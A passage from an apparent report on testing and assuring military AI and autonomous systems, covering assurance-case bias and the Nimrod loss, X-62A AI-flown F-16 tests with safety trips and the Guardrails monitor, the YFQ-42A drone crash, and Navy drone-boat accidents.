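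The main objection to assurance cases is that people can write them to justify a decision they have already made. A safety case completed in 2005 declared the Royal Air Force's Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft safe. On 2 September 2006, fuel leaked on to a hot pipe in a Nimrod over Afghanistan, and the aircraft caught fire and exploded, killing all 14 people on board.

Haddon-Cave found that the manufacturers had taken four years to write the Nimrod safety case, without any contribution from the people who flew and maintained the aircraft at its home base. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session, when about 40 per cent of the risks were still open or poorly controlled, including the one that proved fatal. The London Review of Books article *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes his explanation that those involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

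Haddon-Cave described military safety cases in general as tending towards "self-fulfilling prophesies". *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that writing a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult or even impossible. Even Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who defend the method, find the criticism credible, but they reject the assumption that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development.

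The 2025 framework is open to the same criticism. Under it, developers set the criteria by which other people express their confidence, and must repeat the establish phase until someone accepts the case. None of the phase's seven steps is a decision to cancel the system, so an eager programme team could follow every step and assume that the case will eventually be accepted.

Hawkins replies that writers should challenge each level of their argument before starting the next. In his example of an insulin pump, the writers list three hazards (blood sugar too low, blood sugar too high, and infection), then ask what the list might be missing. Experience with earlier pumps shows that some patients are allergic to the materials, so the writers add this hazard and set up a way for users to report others. An outside reviewer might also have spotted the omission, but perhaps only after the manufacturer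 had chosen the materials.

*Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends also writing a "countercase", which argues that the top-level claim is false. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) explains that, under the same approach, someone must explicitly accept any remaining doubts before the case is complete. In the drone example, a named official would have to accept that nobody had tested the detector in snow. That official would find it harder to say later that the risk was unknown.

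These procedures still depend on the writers' willingness to doubt their own work, so independent data are a stronger safeguard. The British directive requires verification data that are separate from the developers' training and test data, for use by a separate team. If the detector fails on those data, even a persuasive argument cannot justify the claim.

Haddon-Cave also wanted to keep the method. He proposed calling the documents "Risk Cases", making them much shorter, and having the services write them with front-line operators and maintainers instead of paying industry to write them. For AI systems, the services can write these documents only if their contracts give them access to the model and its data.

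It is uncertain how well these remedies work. Hawkins has so far illustrated his method only with the simplified pump, and says independent developers still need to assess it. Meanwhile, officials can ask whether any of a programme's assurance cases has ever led to a redesign, a limit on use or a delay. If none has, they are probably just a formality.

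## The X-62A test aircraft: AI pilots from simulation to flight

An AI component that flies a fighter can crash it, so an early test carries more risk than one of a vehicle detector, which can only draw a box in the wrong place. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, gives the risk of a crash and the lack of any independent control over the software as the reasons aviation had historically prohibited machine learning in such a role.

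In December 2022, the US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, let machine-learning agents fly a modified F-16 called the X-62A. Each agent was a trained model that chose the aircraft's manoeuvres. The flights were mainly part of DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme, which began in 2019 and used dogfighting, or close-range combat between fighters, as its test problem.

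The X-62A, also called VISTA, is a two-seat aircraft that the Air Force Test Pilot School can program to handle like other aircraft, such as a business jet or a drone. It has flown since the 1990s. According to Breaking Defense's *Inside the special F-16 the Air Force is using to test out* (2023), the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) spent about $15 million on upgrades, including a Lockheed Martin computer system that can run agents from different developers.

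### From simulated dogfights to a real jet

In August 2020, eight teams entered agents in a dogfighting contest held in a simulation built by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. The winning agent then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator. The Washington Times (2024) reported that this agent had not yet learned to follow the rules that keep pilots safe, so the score was poor evidence of how well an agent would fight within them.

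Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* describes how one of the four developers prepared its agents for flight. The agents learned by trial and error in millions of simulated dogfights a day, against a league of increasingly capable opponents. Engineers then tested them in a more detailed simulation, and after that in hardware-in-the-loop tests, in which an agent runs on real aircraft hardware but the flight is simulated. The X-62A suits this work because it can serve as its own simulator on the ground.

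Before an agent flew, Shield AI expected it to win more than 90 per cent of its offensive matches and lose fewer than 10 per cent of its defensive ones. The company also measured how smoothly the agent handled the controls and how accurately it used the gun. It gives these thresholds but not its agents' scores.

DARPA skipped its planned flights of the agents on smaller aircraft and went straight to the X-62A, which saved a year or more, according to its *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). AFRL counts 12 flights between 1 and 16 December 2022, shared between ACE and a laboratory programme on longer-range combat. All the opponents were simulated.

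On a typical flight, the pilot in the back seat took the jet to the right altitude and speed. The person in front loaded a simulated set of flight characteristics, then used a tablet to load an agent, and the crew pressed a button to give the agent control. Even when the agent was meant to fly an F-16, the jet imitated a standard F-16 so that the quirks of its own airframe would not affect the results. Engineers could replace one developer's agent with another's in minutes.

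### Why testers accepted an unproven pilot

According to Calspan, which worked on the simulation system, the upgraded computers ran alongside the F-16's original flight controls, and either the safety pilot or the aircraft itself could disconnect the computers.

The aircraft disconnects AI agents through "safety trips", which engineers had proved in the late 1990s, long before anyone installed such an agent. The Air Current reports that this system monitors more than 200 limits. When the jet approaches one, the system disengages the experimental software, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. The limits are slightly tighter than those of an ordinary F-16. USAF Test Pilot School's *VISTA Software Enabled Control Overview*, an older set of slides, gives the permitted load as −2.44 to +6.8 g, where 1 g is the force of normal gravity.

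Recovery takes time, so the limits have to leave room for it. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that after a trip "things still look like they’re going bad initially". A jet diving at 500 feet a second from 10,000 feet above the ground would hit it in 20 seconds, but from 2,000 feet it would take only four.

The team relied on training rules, which pilots also follow in practice combat, to keep the jet away from another aircraft, because limits on the jet's own motion do not do this. Johns Hopkins APL wrote the software that connected every agent to the X-62A, put training rules and safety protocols into it, and monitored them. Shield AI lists a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a minimum separation of 1,000 feet among the criteria for calling off a fight. The safety pilot could also switch off the agent at any time.

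With these protections, Gray said, the school rated every test flight "low risk", meaning no more dangerous than a normal F-16 flight. This is run-time assurance, used here to make early testing possible. Before the agent flew, testers had to prove that the trips and the original flight controls still worked after the upgrade, rather than that the agent itself was safe. They did this in the autumn of 2022 and could then change the agent as often as they liked, because the parts that protected the crew stayed the same. An AFRL official credited the trips with letting the team revise an agent and fly it again within hours without raising new airworthiness issues.

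### The 21 flights and the first live opponent

The ACE team made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, according to DefenseScoop (2024). Over those flights it changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, an average of nearly 5,000 per flight. That pace is fast for military aviation, but the line count does not show how many faults the team found or corrected.

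The flights are also weaker evidence about any one agent because several developers' agents shared them and the software kept changing. Even if a single version had flown all 21 without a serious fault, and the flights were independent, the true rate of serious faults could still be up to 13 per cent of flights at 95 per cent confidence.

In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16 for the first time. The team started with defensive manoeuvres, then moved to offensive ones and finally to nose-to-nose attacks. Kohler reports that the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their combined closing speed, they were just over a second from collision.

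The safety pilots never had to use their switch during these dogfights. This is encouraging, but it does not cover automatic trips or the other flights. The official accounts give no count of automatic trips or breaches of the training rules. The Washington Times reported that neither DARPA nor AFRL disclosed who won.

The missing count of trips matters more to a tester than the missing score. An agent that flew perfectly and one that the safety system had to rescue on every flight could both finish the programme without an accident. An accident-free record is therefore good evidence for the safety arrangement but weak evidence for the agent. To judge the agent, an official would need to know how often each version triggered a trip and what it was trying to do at the time.

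Live dogfights continued in 2024, according to DARPA's *ACE*. Copp (2024), in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*, reported that Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the X-62A that May while an agent flew it at more than 550 miles per hour in pursuit of a crewed jet. Kendall's willingness to fly showed confidence in the whole arrangement, including the safety pilot. DARPA was also measuring how far pilots trusted the agents.

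### Where flight differed from simulation

After the first flights, ACE's manager, Ryan Hefron, said the team had encountered no major issues. He said it had found "some differences compared to simulation-based results" but did not say what they were.

Shield AI reports that in early flights its agent closed in too aggressively for a gun shot, which made live engagements difficult. Test pilots suggested a rule of thumb that limits closing speed according to the distance to the target. Engineers added the rule to the agent's training, and the company reports that precision and safety improved at the next test event. More hours in the same simulator might never have corrected the problem, because rewarding an agent mainly for simulated kills does little to discourage approaches that pilots consider unmanageable.

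Edwards Air Force Base, where the school is located, says updated agents were sometimes flying within 14 hours. This leaves little time to check whether a correction has made the agent worse at something else. The safety trips still protect the crew, but they do not detect an agent that now fights worse while staying within the limits.

The school's students and Lockheed Martin studied the gap more directly in 2025, in a project called Have Remy. They trained agents to evade missiles in many simplified simulations with randomly varied conditions. The aim was for the agents to adapt to a range of conditions wide enough to include those of a real flight. Aerospace America reports that Lockheed developed dozens of agents and moved the best through increasingly realistic simulators. At least five reached the final stage, which was about six flights that autumn against simulated missiles.

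Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports more than 100 test points on those flights. According to Autonomy Global's *Burning Down the Miracles*, the agents pulled just under 6 g without the pilots having to intervene. But the agents were not always predictable. James Wang, a flight-test engineer, recalled one that turned left by banking right and pushing, where a pilot would have banked left and pulled. The manoeuvre left the crew floating out of their seats. It might be harmless in an uncrewed aircraft, but a human wingman would struggle to anticipate it.

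The participants agreed that the agents had moved successfully from simulation to flight. They did not judge this by the number of missiles evaded, since some were impossible to evade. Lockheed says it used new monitoring algorithms to compare the agents' behaviour in flight and in simulation, and that its simulator could recreate what happened in flight. Its account includes no measurements of the difference, so outsiders have only the team's judgement that it was small.

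### A safety monitor with a gap of its own

A safety trip ends the test each time it fires. That is acceptable in research, but an aircraft in combat may need to fly close to its limits for minutes at a time. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports flight tests of a gentler monitor on the X-62A. Singletary co-founded a company that develops such technology.

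The monitor, called Guardrails, repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre at that moment. On the X-62A, this was a level 180-degree turn. The monitor finds the smallest safety margin along the predicted path, *h*, and uses it to mix the pilot's command with the backup command:

final command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × backup command

*λ* = e^(−*βh*)

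Here *β* is a positive number that sets how close to a limit the monitor starts to take over. *λ* is close to 0 when the margin is large, leaving the pilot in full control, and reaches 1 when the margin falls to zero and the backup manoeuvre takes over completely. At *λ* = 0.5, a pilot who demands 3 g when the backup requires 1 g would get 2 g.

Engineers tested Guardrails at 14 test points over five flights in September 2024, while a human pilot tried to break the limits. Guardrails kept the jet between 18,700 and 22,700 feet and out of a forbidden area. It did less well at keeping the load between 0.2 and 4 g, and the measured load went outside those limits by fractions of a g. For this limit, Guardrails only capped the command, assuming that the aircraft would settle at the commanded load without overshooting, but the real mechanisms that move the control surfaces were more complicated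 than the model.

Singletary and colleagues count all 14 test points as successes. But the overshoots show that the gap between simulation and flight can affect a monitor as well as the agent it supervises. The monitor's mathematical guarantee applies to a simplified model of the aircraft, here a single point with no wind acting on it. Engineers can allow for the difference by setting the cap slightly inside the true limit, but they need flight data to know how much room to leave. The jet also bounced gently when the pilot pushed against an altitude limit, and the monitor intervened earlier than necessary near the floor.

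None of these flights had an AI agent in control. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) had paired a related monitor with a neural network, but only in simulation. Telling a pilot to break the limits is a demanding test, but an AI agent may find combinations of commands that a person would not think of.

### Real sensors and ordinary F-16s

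*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the X-62A's flights had not yet included real sensors, contested environments, uncooperative opponents, or any mission other than air combat. The agents could fight an opponent but had not had to find one with the jet's own sensors.

Testers began to address this in April 2026 with HAVE HEAT, a project in which agents steered the jet towards airborne targets using live data from an infrared sensor. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the agents made 27 intercepts in eight flights. Calculating a success rate would also require the number of attempts. In the same month, a parallel project put an outside developer's agent on the aircraft and tested stronger safety rules. *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (Kohler) reports that engineers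 finished the ground tests for both projects within three months, and that the jet will next receive a radar.

There is only one X-62A, and in late 2022 only three people were qualified as its safety pilots. The Air Force and DARPA have therefore converted a group of standard F-16s under a programme called VENOM. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was flying one of them at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The conversion kit leaves the jet's core software unchanged, and a pilot can change between human and AI control with a switch. DARPA plans to use these jets to test agents in combat beyond visual range and in groups of aircraft. Its programme manager, James Valpiani, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI would perform in war and how far it could be trusted.

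InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026) reports that the Air Force received more than 30 proposals for X-62A flights in fiscal years 2027 and 2028, but had planned to choose three research scenarios. Pilots will stay aboard during these flights.

### How far the results carry over to an uncrewed aircraft

When the safety system trips on the X-62A, a person takes the controls. An uncrewed aircraft has to finish the recovery itself, then decide whether to continue, circle or return to base. A remote operator could make that decision, but only while the data link works, and an enemy will try to jam it. The X-62A flights did not test whether the aircraft could make that decision itself because it never had to.

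The trips also return the jet to flight controls that the Air Force has used on F-16s for decades. A new uncrewed aircraft may have flight controls almost as unproven as the agent, so its developers would need separate evidence for those controls before treating them as a safe fallback.

The X-62A can imitate the handling of a drone such as the MQ-20, which helps test whether an agent can control one. It does not reproduce the drone's sensors, computers or radio links. An agent that relies on an infrared sensor could therefore perform worse on the drone, as the German detector did with a different camera.

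Training rules limit the evidence further. If an agent has fought only above 10,000 feet, against pilots who keep their distance, its tests don't show how it would behave at low level against an enemy who ignores those rules. A service may also want to relax the limits once nobody is aboard, for example by allowing tighter turns. The agent would then be flying outside its operating envelope, the range of conditions in which tests have shown it to work.

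Comparisons between simulated and real flights are likely to carry over best to uncrewed aircraft. If a simulator correctly predicted how several agents would behave on the X-62A, including where they would fail, developers would have better reason to use its methods for an uncrewed aircraft. They would still need to fly the new aircraft to measure how it differs from its simulation. On those flights, testers could give the agent bad commands and cut the data link to find out whether the aircraft recovers when no pilot can take over.

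## Uncrewed aircraft and boats that failed in testing, 2025 and 2026

The X-62A carried a pilot who could take over when an AI agent went wrong, but the US Air Force's new combat drones and the US Navy's drone boats have nobody aboard. During tests in 2025 and 2026, one of the drones crashed, one boat ran into another, and a third boat capsized the vessel towing it. An Air Force official cited the crash in support of taking risks in testing, since when a fault destroys a prototype, engineers can correct it before units depend on the aircraft. That argument is weaker if engineers learned little from the crash or could have learned the same thing from a safer test.

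### Two suppliers for one aircraft

The Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) is a drone that flies alongside a crewed fighter and takes broad instructions from that fighter's pilot. The programme's first phase has two designs, the YFQ-42A from General Atomics and the YFQ-44A from Anduril (the Y marks a prototype). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* explains that each has two layers of control software. The flight autonomy, which includes the autopilot, handles the basics of flying. The mission autonomy, or "AI pilot", turns the operator's instructions into manoeuvres and directs the flight software to carry them out.

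Different companies supply the aircraft and the mission autonomy software. RTX Collins began flight tests of its software on the YFQ-42A, and Shield AI, which had prepared agents for the X-62A, began testing its own on the YFQ-44A. Both companies' software connects to the aircraft through the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, a standard interface that the government owns. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* gives the main reason for this approach as avoiding "vendor lock", in which a service must keep buying from one company because no other product fits. The common interface lets the Air Force replace the mission software and keep the aircraft.

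The split also helps testers, who can try new mission software on an aircraft whose behaviour they already know. But it adds another way to fail. Even if a standard ensures that both sides interpret a message in the same way, the mission software may request a turn that the aircraft cannot make at its current weight. The Air Force's February 2026 announcement described each company's software on a different aircraft. That is good evidence that the standard works with two products, but weaker evidence that one product can move from one aircraft to the other. The Air Force has since signed contracts with six software suppliers, which makes 12 possible pairings with the two aircraft.

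Operators also joined the testing early. The Air Force created an Experimental Operations Unit, about the size of a squadron, to prepare the drones for service. In April 2026 its airmen flew the YFQ-44A from Edwards Air Force Base, working with the base's test wing. The U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* calls this "earlier, operator-driven experimentation". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force's Experimental Ops Unit Flies and Maintains Anduril CCA* reports that members of the unit, rather than engineers and test pilots, ran the event.

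The aim was to refine the procedures for deploying and maintaining the drones under threat. A test pilot's flight provides little evidence of how many mechanics a forward base needs or which steps a tired crew will skip. Still, the unit's members will come to know the drones better than most later crews, so a task they can manage may be too hard for a normal squadron.

### The crash of 6 April 2026

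On 6 April, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after taking off from an airport that General Atomics owns in the California desert. General Atomics' *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026) reported no injuries and announced a pause in flights. On 21 May, the company's *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) said that the aircraft was a total loss and that it had crashed because the autopilot miscalculated its weight and centre of gravity. General Atomics had changed the software, technical authorities had approved the change after a joint review with the Air Force, and YFQ-42A flights had resumed.

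The autopilot was a new design. David Alexander, the president of General Atomics' aircraft business, said the company's standard autopilot had flown close to 700,000 sorties on long-endurance drones that do not manoeuvre hard (Trimble, 2026, *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*). The new one, built for the sharp turns of a fighter, had made about 43 flights. The company had little earlier work of this kind to draw on, because it based its bid on an experimental drone that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)*, favoured endurance over speed and manoeuvrability.

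Trimble calls the design a "non-linear inversion autopilot". This type of autopilot uses a mathematical model of the aircraft to work backwards from the manoeuvre requested by the mission software to the control movements that should produce it. The calculation depends on the aircraft's weight and balance. If the weight in the model is 10 per cent too low, the autopilot will command 10 per cent too little lift in level flight, and without correction the aircraft would drop about 12 metres in the first five seconds. If the centre of gravity in the model is wrong, a given control movement will raise or lower the nose by more or less than calculated. Feedback from sensors normally corrects small errors, but an aircraft that has just taken off is slow and close to the ground, so there is little time to correct them.

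The fault General Atomics identified was in the autopilot, not in the mission autonomy, the part that the programme calls AI. No test of the AI component alone would have found it. The YFQ-42A's flight controls were new, unlike the X-62A's, so they were not a dependable fallback for unproven mission software. Operators who heard only that "a CCA crashed" might trust the AI pilot less, although the crash was not evidence against it.

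### Whether ground tests should have caught it

Engineers can measure an aircraft's weight and balance on the ground by putting scales under its wheels. They load it with different amounts of fuel and equipment and compare the readings with the autopilot's figures. If the autopilot had a wrong number or used a wrong formula, this check could have exposed the mistake before take-off.

It would not have worked if the error arose only in flight, for example because acceleration disturbed a fuel gauge. The YFQ-42A had been flying since August 2025, so a load, manoeuvre or software version that earlier flights had not included presumably triggered the fault. Neither General Atomics nor the Air Force has said publicly which.

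Simulation could have covered errors of both kinds. Engineers could have connected the real flight computer to a simulated aircraft, then made that aircraft heavier, lighter or differently balanced than the autopilot assumed. This could have shown how large an error the autopilot could handle, even if nobody had predicted this particular miscalculation. The simulator would have needed independently measured weight and balance figures, though, because if engineers had copied a wrong figure into both the autopilot and the simulator, the two would have matched and the simulated flight would have gone well.

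A ground test probably could have revealed the problem, but the public evidence lacks the details needed for a firm judgement. Alexander's defence was mainly about speed. "The customer says move quick, and we're moving quick," he told Trimble.

### What the programme gained by accepting the risk

Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's purchases of fighters and advanced aircraft, said in Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight* that the response to the crash "validates our approach to accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk". The reasoning is that a fault in testing means losing a prototype and some time, but the same fault in service could ground a fleet during a war or send a drone into the crewed fighter beside it. If a programme won't risk losing prototypes, it will test them gently, and faults that only hard flying exposes will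 remain when the aircraft enters service. The argument is stronger for drones than for crewed aircraft because a drone can crash without killing anyone.

The crash did fairly little harm to the programme. It lost one of several aircraft, and the YFQ-42A did not fly for about six weeks. EurAsian Times (2026) noted that the pause also left less time to collect data on autonomy and integration. Helfrich said the programme as a whole "never missed a beat", because the operators' exercise with Anduril's drone went ahead in the same week. Having two designs from two companies made the loss of one prototype much less disruptive.

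After the crash, engineers corrected a fault that could have destroyed more aircraft later. The programme's quick recovery is evidence that it can afford a crash, but does not establish that a crash was necessary to find the fault. If scales or a simulator could have found it, the Air Force could have learned of it for much less than the price of an aircraft.

Flight tests are also much better at exposing frequent faults than rare ones. If flights are independent, a fault that occurs on one flight in 43 has a 64 per cent chance of appearing within 43 flights. A fault that occurs on one flight in 1,000 has only a 4 per cent chance, yet it would occur 15 times on average if 150 drones made 100 flights each. Bold flying at this stage therefore removes some of the operational risk but leaves most rare faults to be found in later tests or in service.

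GAO has found that Pentagon programmes often take another kind of risk by starting rapid development with technology that is not ready. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that 18 of 40 programmes had immature technology when they entered the Pentagon's fast route for prototypes and fielding between 2018 and 2025. Programmes that GAO reviewed were reaching the end without anything they could field. GAO recommended that programmes either hold back immature technologies or develop them separately, and the Pentagon agreed.

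GAO did not assess the CCA individually, so these figures can't be used to judge it. Following the advice for the YFQ-42A would have meant proving the new autopilot on another aircraft first. That might have exposed errors in the autopilot's general method, but not a wrong figure for the YFQ-42A's weight, because the model inside this kind of autopilot has to match the aircraft it flies.

### Missiles, formations and the December exercise

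The Air Force ordered both drones into production on 17 June 2026, less than four weeks after the YFQ-42A returned to flight. Much of the more demanding testing came after the order.

| Date | Test or decision |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | First flight of the YFQ-42A |
| February 2026 | Air Force announces flights with mission autonomy and the start of weapons integration tests |
| April 2026 | YFQ-42A crashes; operators fly the YFQ-44A |
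| May 2026 | YFQ-42A returns to flight |
| June 2026 | Production contracts for both aircraft and for mission software |
| July 2026 | YFQ-44A fires a missile |
| November 2026 | YFQ-42A fires a missile; reports of CCAs flying in formation under Shield AI's software |
| December 2026 | Both types due to take part in the exercise Emerald Flag |
| By summer 2027 | Air Force expects to choose a main supplier of mission software |

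Defence Industry Europe reported that, at the time of the contracts, the Air Force said both aircraft met rigorous requirements and were ready for full-scale manufacturing. Neither had yet fired a missile or joined a large exercise. The Air Force can justify buying the aircraft before the AI pilot is mature because it buys the two separately. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* describes mission autonomy as "software sold separately", which the service can easily update. This justification does not cover the aircraft's structure, engine or weapons bay, where a fault found late could mean modifying every drone already built.

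Both missile tests took place over the Mojave Desert. DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026) reports that each drone fired an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, at a digital target. The YFQ-44A carried its missile under the wing, and the YFQ-42A launched one from an internal bay. Before these tests, the Air Force had flown the drones with inert missiles that stayed attached.

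Firing at a simulated target can show that the missile leaves the aircraft safely and that the command to fire reaches it, but not that the drone would find a real enemy or that the missile would hit one. For the YFQ-42A, the launch also tested the kind of calculation that had gone wrong in April, since releasing a missile instantly changes an aircraft's weight and balance. According to the U.S. Air Force, a person controlled the weapon's release, at least in July, so the July shot provides no evidence of how the mission autonomy would handle that decision by itself.

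The formation flights tested the mission autonomy more directly. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reported that Shield AI's software had for the first time flown several CCAs together and carried out tactics for fighting aircraft beyond visual range. Software that handles one aircraft well can still fail with several, for example if two drones move to fill the same gap.

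Emerald Flag will be the drones' first large exercise. *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reports that two of each type flew about 1,785 miles from Nevada to Florida for it in early December. The exercise usually focuses on the networks that aircraft and commanders use to exchange information. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, director of operations at the experimental unit, said the drones would join older and newer crewed fighters in an attack and go through the whole chain of steps live. He wanted to know whether the radio works and whether the button for "target" does what it should. A test of a single drone could only partly answer these integration questions.

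Bartlett also expected such events to build "trust in the CCA". Frank Kendall, the former Air Force secretary who rode in the X-62A, similarly said in *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026) that operators have to build up a basis for trust over time, through simulation and exercises. Whether that trust will be calibrated depends on what the operators experience. If everything works in a small exercise, pilots would have reason to trust the drones in similar conditions but would learn little about when to stop trusting them. Testers could cut a data link or give a drone an instruction it cannot carry out, so that pilots also learn how it fails.

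These tests came too late to inform the June decision to start production, but they can still inform how many drones to order after the first batches and when squadrons may use them. The Air Force wants more than 150 by the end of the decade and at least 500 by 2032.

Operators could also influence the choice of mission software. Airforce Technology reports that suppliers will compete in two six-month phases before the Air Force selects a main one, and that the Air Force has linked payment to operational suitability and users' feedback. This gives suppliers a financial reason to fix what operators dislike. It could also favour software that is pleasant to use over software that shows its limits clearly, so the Air Force would need to measure performance separately.

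Outsiders may not be able to check how the results affect these choices. The Air Force told DefenseScoop that it would give limited details after Emerald Flag and would not say beforehand what outcomes it wanted. Secrecy about tactics is reasonable, but unless officials have at least recorded their criteria privately, they could describe almost any result as a success.

### The drone boats of 2025

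The Navy's drone boats also combine one company's vehicle with another's autonomy software, and their failures involved the connection between the two. In 2025 the Pentagon was hurrying to meet an August deadline under Replicator, a $1 billion effort to field thousands of cheap drones. Replicator included the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft, a 16-foot boat from BlackSea Technologies. L3Harris and Anduril had each written software to operate the boats autonomously.

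Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* gives the fullest account of what happened on 23 June, in a passage quoted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026). Support vessels were towing several of the boats out of a harbour in California for a test, with the boats' engines in neutral. Crews were to leave autonomy mode off until they reached open water, but an operator on the dock accidentally sent one boat a message that disabled the lock on autonomy mode.

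That boat ran L3Harris's software, which required it to stay 80 metres from every other object, but it was tied to a towboat. The drone sped up, slowed down and swung from side to side in front of the towboat, whose captain had no way to stop it. The towboat capsized and threw him into the water. The drone then turned back towards him at speed, for reasons that are still unclear, and another captain drove his vessel between them. A third boat rescued the man, who was not seriously injured. The episode lasted three minutes.

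Keeping 80 metres away from other objects is a sensible rule at sea, and the software might have passed any component test of it, but the boat could not follow the rule under tow. Engineers could have discovered this by asking what the boat would do if autonomy came on at each stage from dock to open water. They could then have tried the dangerous cases in simulation, without putting the towing boat's captain at risk.

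The second accident happened a few weeks later, in a test meant to show off the Pentagon's best drone boats. According to Reuters, one boat stalled, and another hit its starboard side while officials were trying to fix a software problem. The boats came from two rival companies, BlackSea and Saronic. The Maritime Executive (2025) describes video in which the moving boat hits a wave, rides over the front of the stationary one and appears to continue on its course.

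The public accounts leave open whether the moving boat failed to detect the stalled one, or detected it and did not turn. A better detector would fix only the first fault. Early tests with a stationary target, such as an empty hull or a large buoy, could have distinguished between these faults at little risk. Any boat may stall, so every boat in a drone fleet needs to be able to avoid a stopped one.

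An anonymous person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from a mix of software failures and human error, including communication breakdowns between the boats' onboard systems and the external autonomy software. Reuters cited only this one source, and the Navy declined to comment. The claim is compatible with the other accounts of the June accident. In DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, a Navy spokesperson attributed that accident to an "inadvertent command" that started the engine, but did not answer when asked whether a person or a malfunction had sent it.

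In Manson's account the operator was at fault, and L3Harris said the operator was not its employee. But people press wrong buttons often enough that designers should expect it. A single message had a far larger effect than its sender intended, as it did when the Patriot officer ordered launchers to "ready" without meaning to fire.

### What changed after the accidents

The Navy halted the June test for a safety stand-down and added procedures. According to Manson, the boats also received a physical button to block accidental commands and a prominent display of their current mode, and rival companies were to begin sharing safety lessons.

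The button is the most useful of these changes because it does not depend on the software or the radio link. If an operator sent a mistaken message on one launch in 1,000 and a crew forgot to set the button on one in 100, both errors would occur on one launch in 100,000, assuming they are independent. They may not be when everyone is rushing to meet the same deadline. The display lets a towboat captain see that something is wrong before the engine starts. Neither change would have prevented the July collision, in which both boats were supposed to be operating by themselves.

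Reuters reported that after the collision, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that had bought technology for the tests, indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth close to $20 million. Reuters also reported that the Navy office that buys the boats came under review after a series of setbacks. The Navy had already dismissed the office's admiral after an inspector general upheld a complaint against him, so his removal was not a response to the collision.

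Pausing a contract puts pressure on a supplier, but it does not fix the interface between the supplier's software and another company's boat. If each company tests only its own part, the same fault can remain after a military service changes supplier. One remedy is to make one person responsible for the complete boat and give that person access to the logs from both the software and the boat.

The Navy's tests came before any combat use, but they were not early. BlackSea was already making dozens of boats a month, and the tow accident happened less than two months before Replicator's deadline. In April the buying office had publicised a successful demonstration of the boats' control software, but this was evidence only that the software could work under that day's conditions. Replicator delivered hundreds of drones by August instead of the planned thousands. Manson writes that Replicator's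 creators were still not comfortable putting live ammunition on an uncrewed boat. In that respect, the test evidence did limit what the Pentagon was willing to do with the boats.

### When bystanders share the risk

Some tests also endanger people outside the programme. According to DefenseScoop, the tow accident happened inside a marina. A runaway boat there could have hit a bystander. The danger would be greater if a team switched off collision avoidance on an autonomous boat and sent the boat across water that rowers use.

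Testers can have good reasons to disable a safety function. If they want to measure how well a boat holds a course, a system that steers around obstacles will spoil the results, and early in development the function may not work at all. But the hazard remains, so something else has to provide protection, such as closed water, a low speed limit, or a lookout with a switch that stops the engine. Rowers can't be relied on to avoid the boat, because they face backwards and may not see it coming.

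As with the X-62A, a team can confirm that a boat's safety system works before testing its navigation. It can check that the stop switch works at the full range of the radio and that the engine cuts out if the signal disappears. The team should repeat these checks whenever someone changes the software or turns a function off.

The argument for accepting risk in testing also depends on who agreed to the risk. General Atomics was flying an uncrewed aircraft from its own desert airport and mainly risked losing the aircraft. The towboat captain had at least agreed to take part in a test, although nobody had given him a way to stop the boat behind him. A passing rower would not have agreed to any risk, and a safer product a few years later would not compensate someone killed by its prototype.

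## Experiments on whether evidence calibrates operators' trust

Air Force officials expect exercises to build pilots' trust in the new combat drones. An assurance case is meant to give operators reasons to trust a system in some conditions and doubt it in others. Both depend on people adjusting their trust to the evidence. Psychologists have tested whether people do this, at first mostly with students and more recently with soldiers and cadets. Information about an aid's reliability often changes how much people trust it and how readily they accept its advice. There is much less evidence that it helps them tell good advice from bad.

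### Comparing reliance with correctness

Suppose a system labels 100 aircraft as "hostile" or "not hostile" and is right about 80 of them. Two operators each accept 80 of its labels.

| | First operator | Second operator |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 64 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
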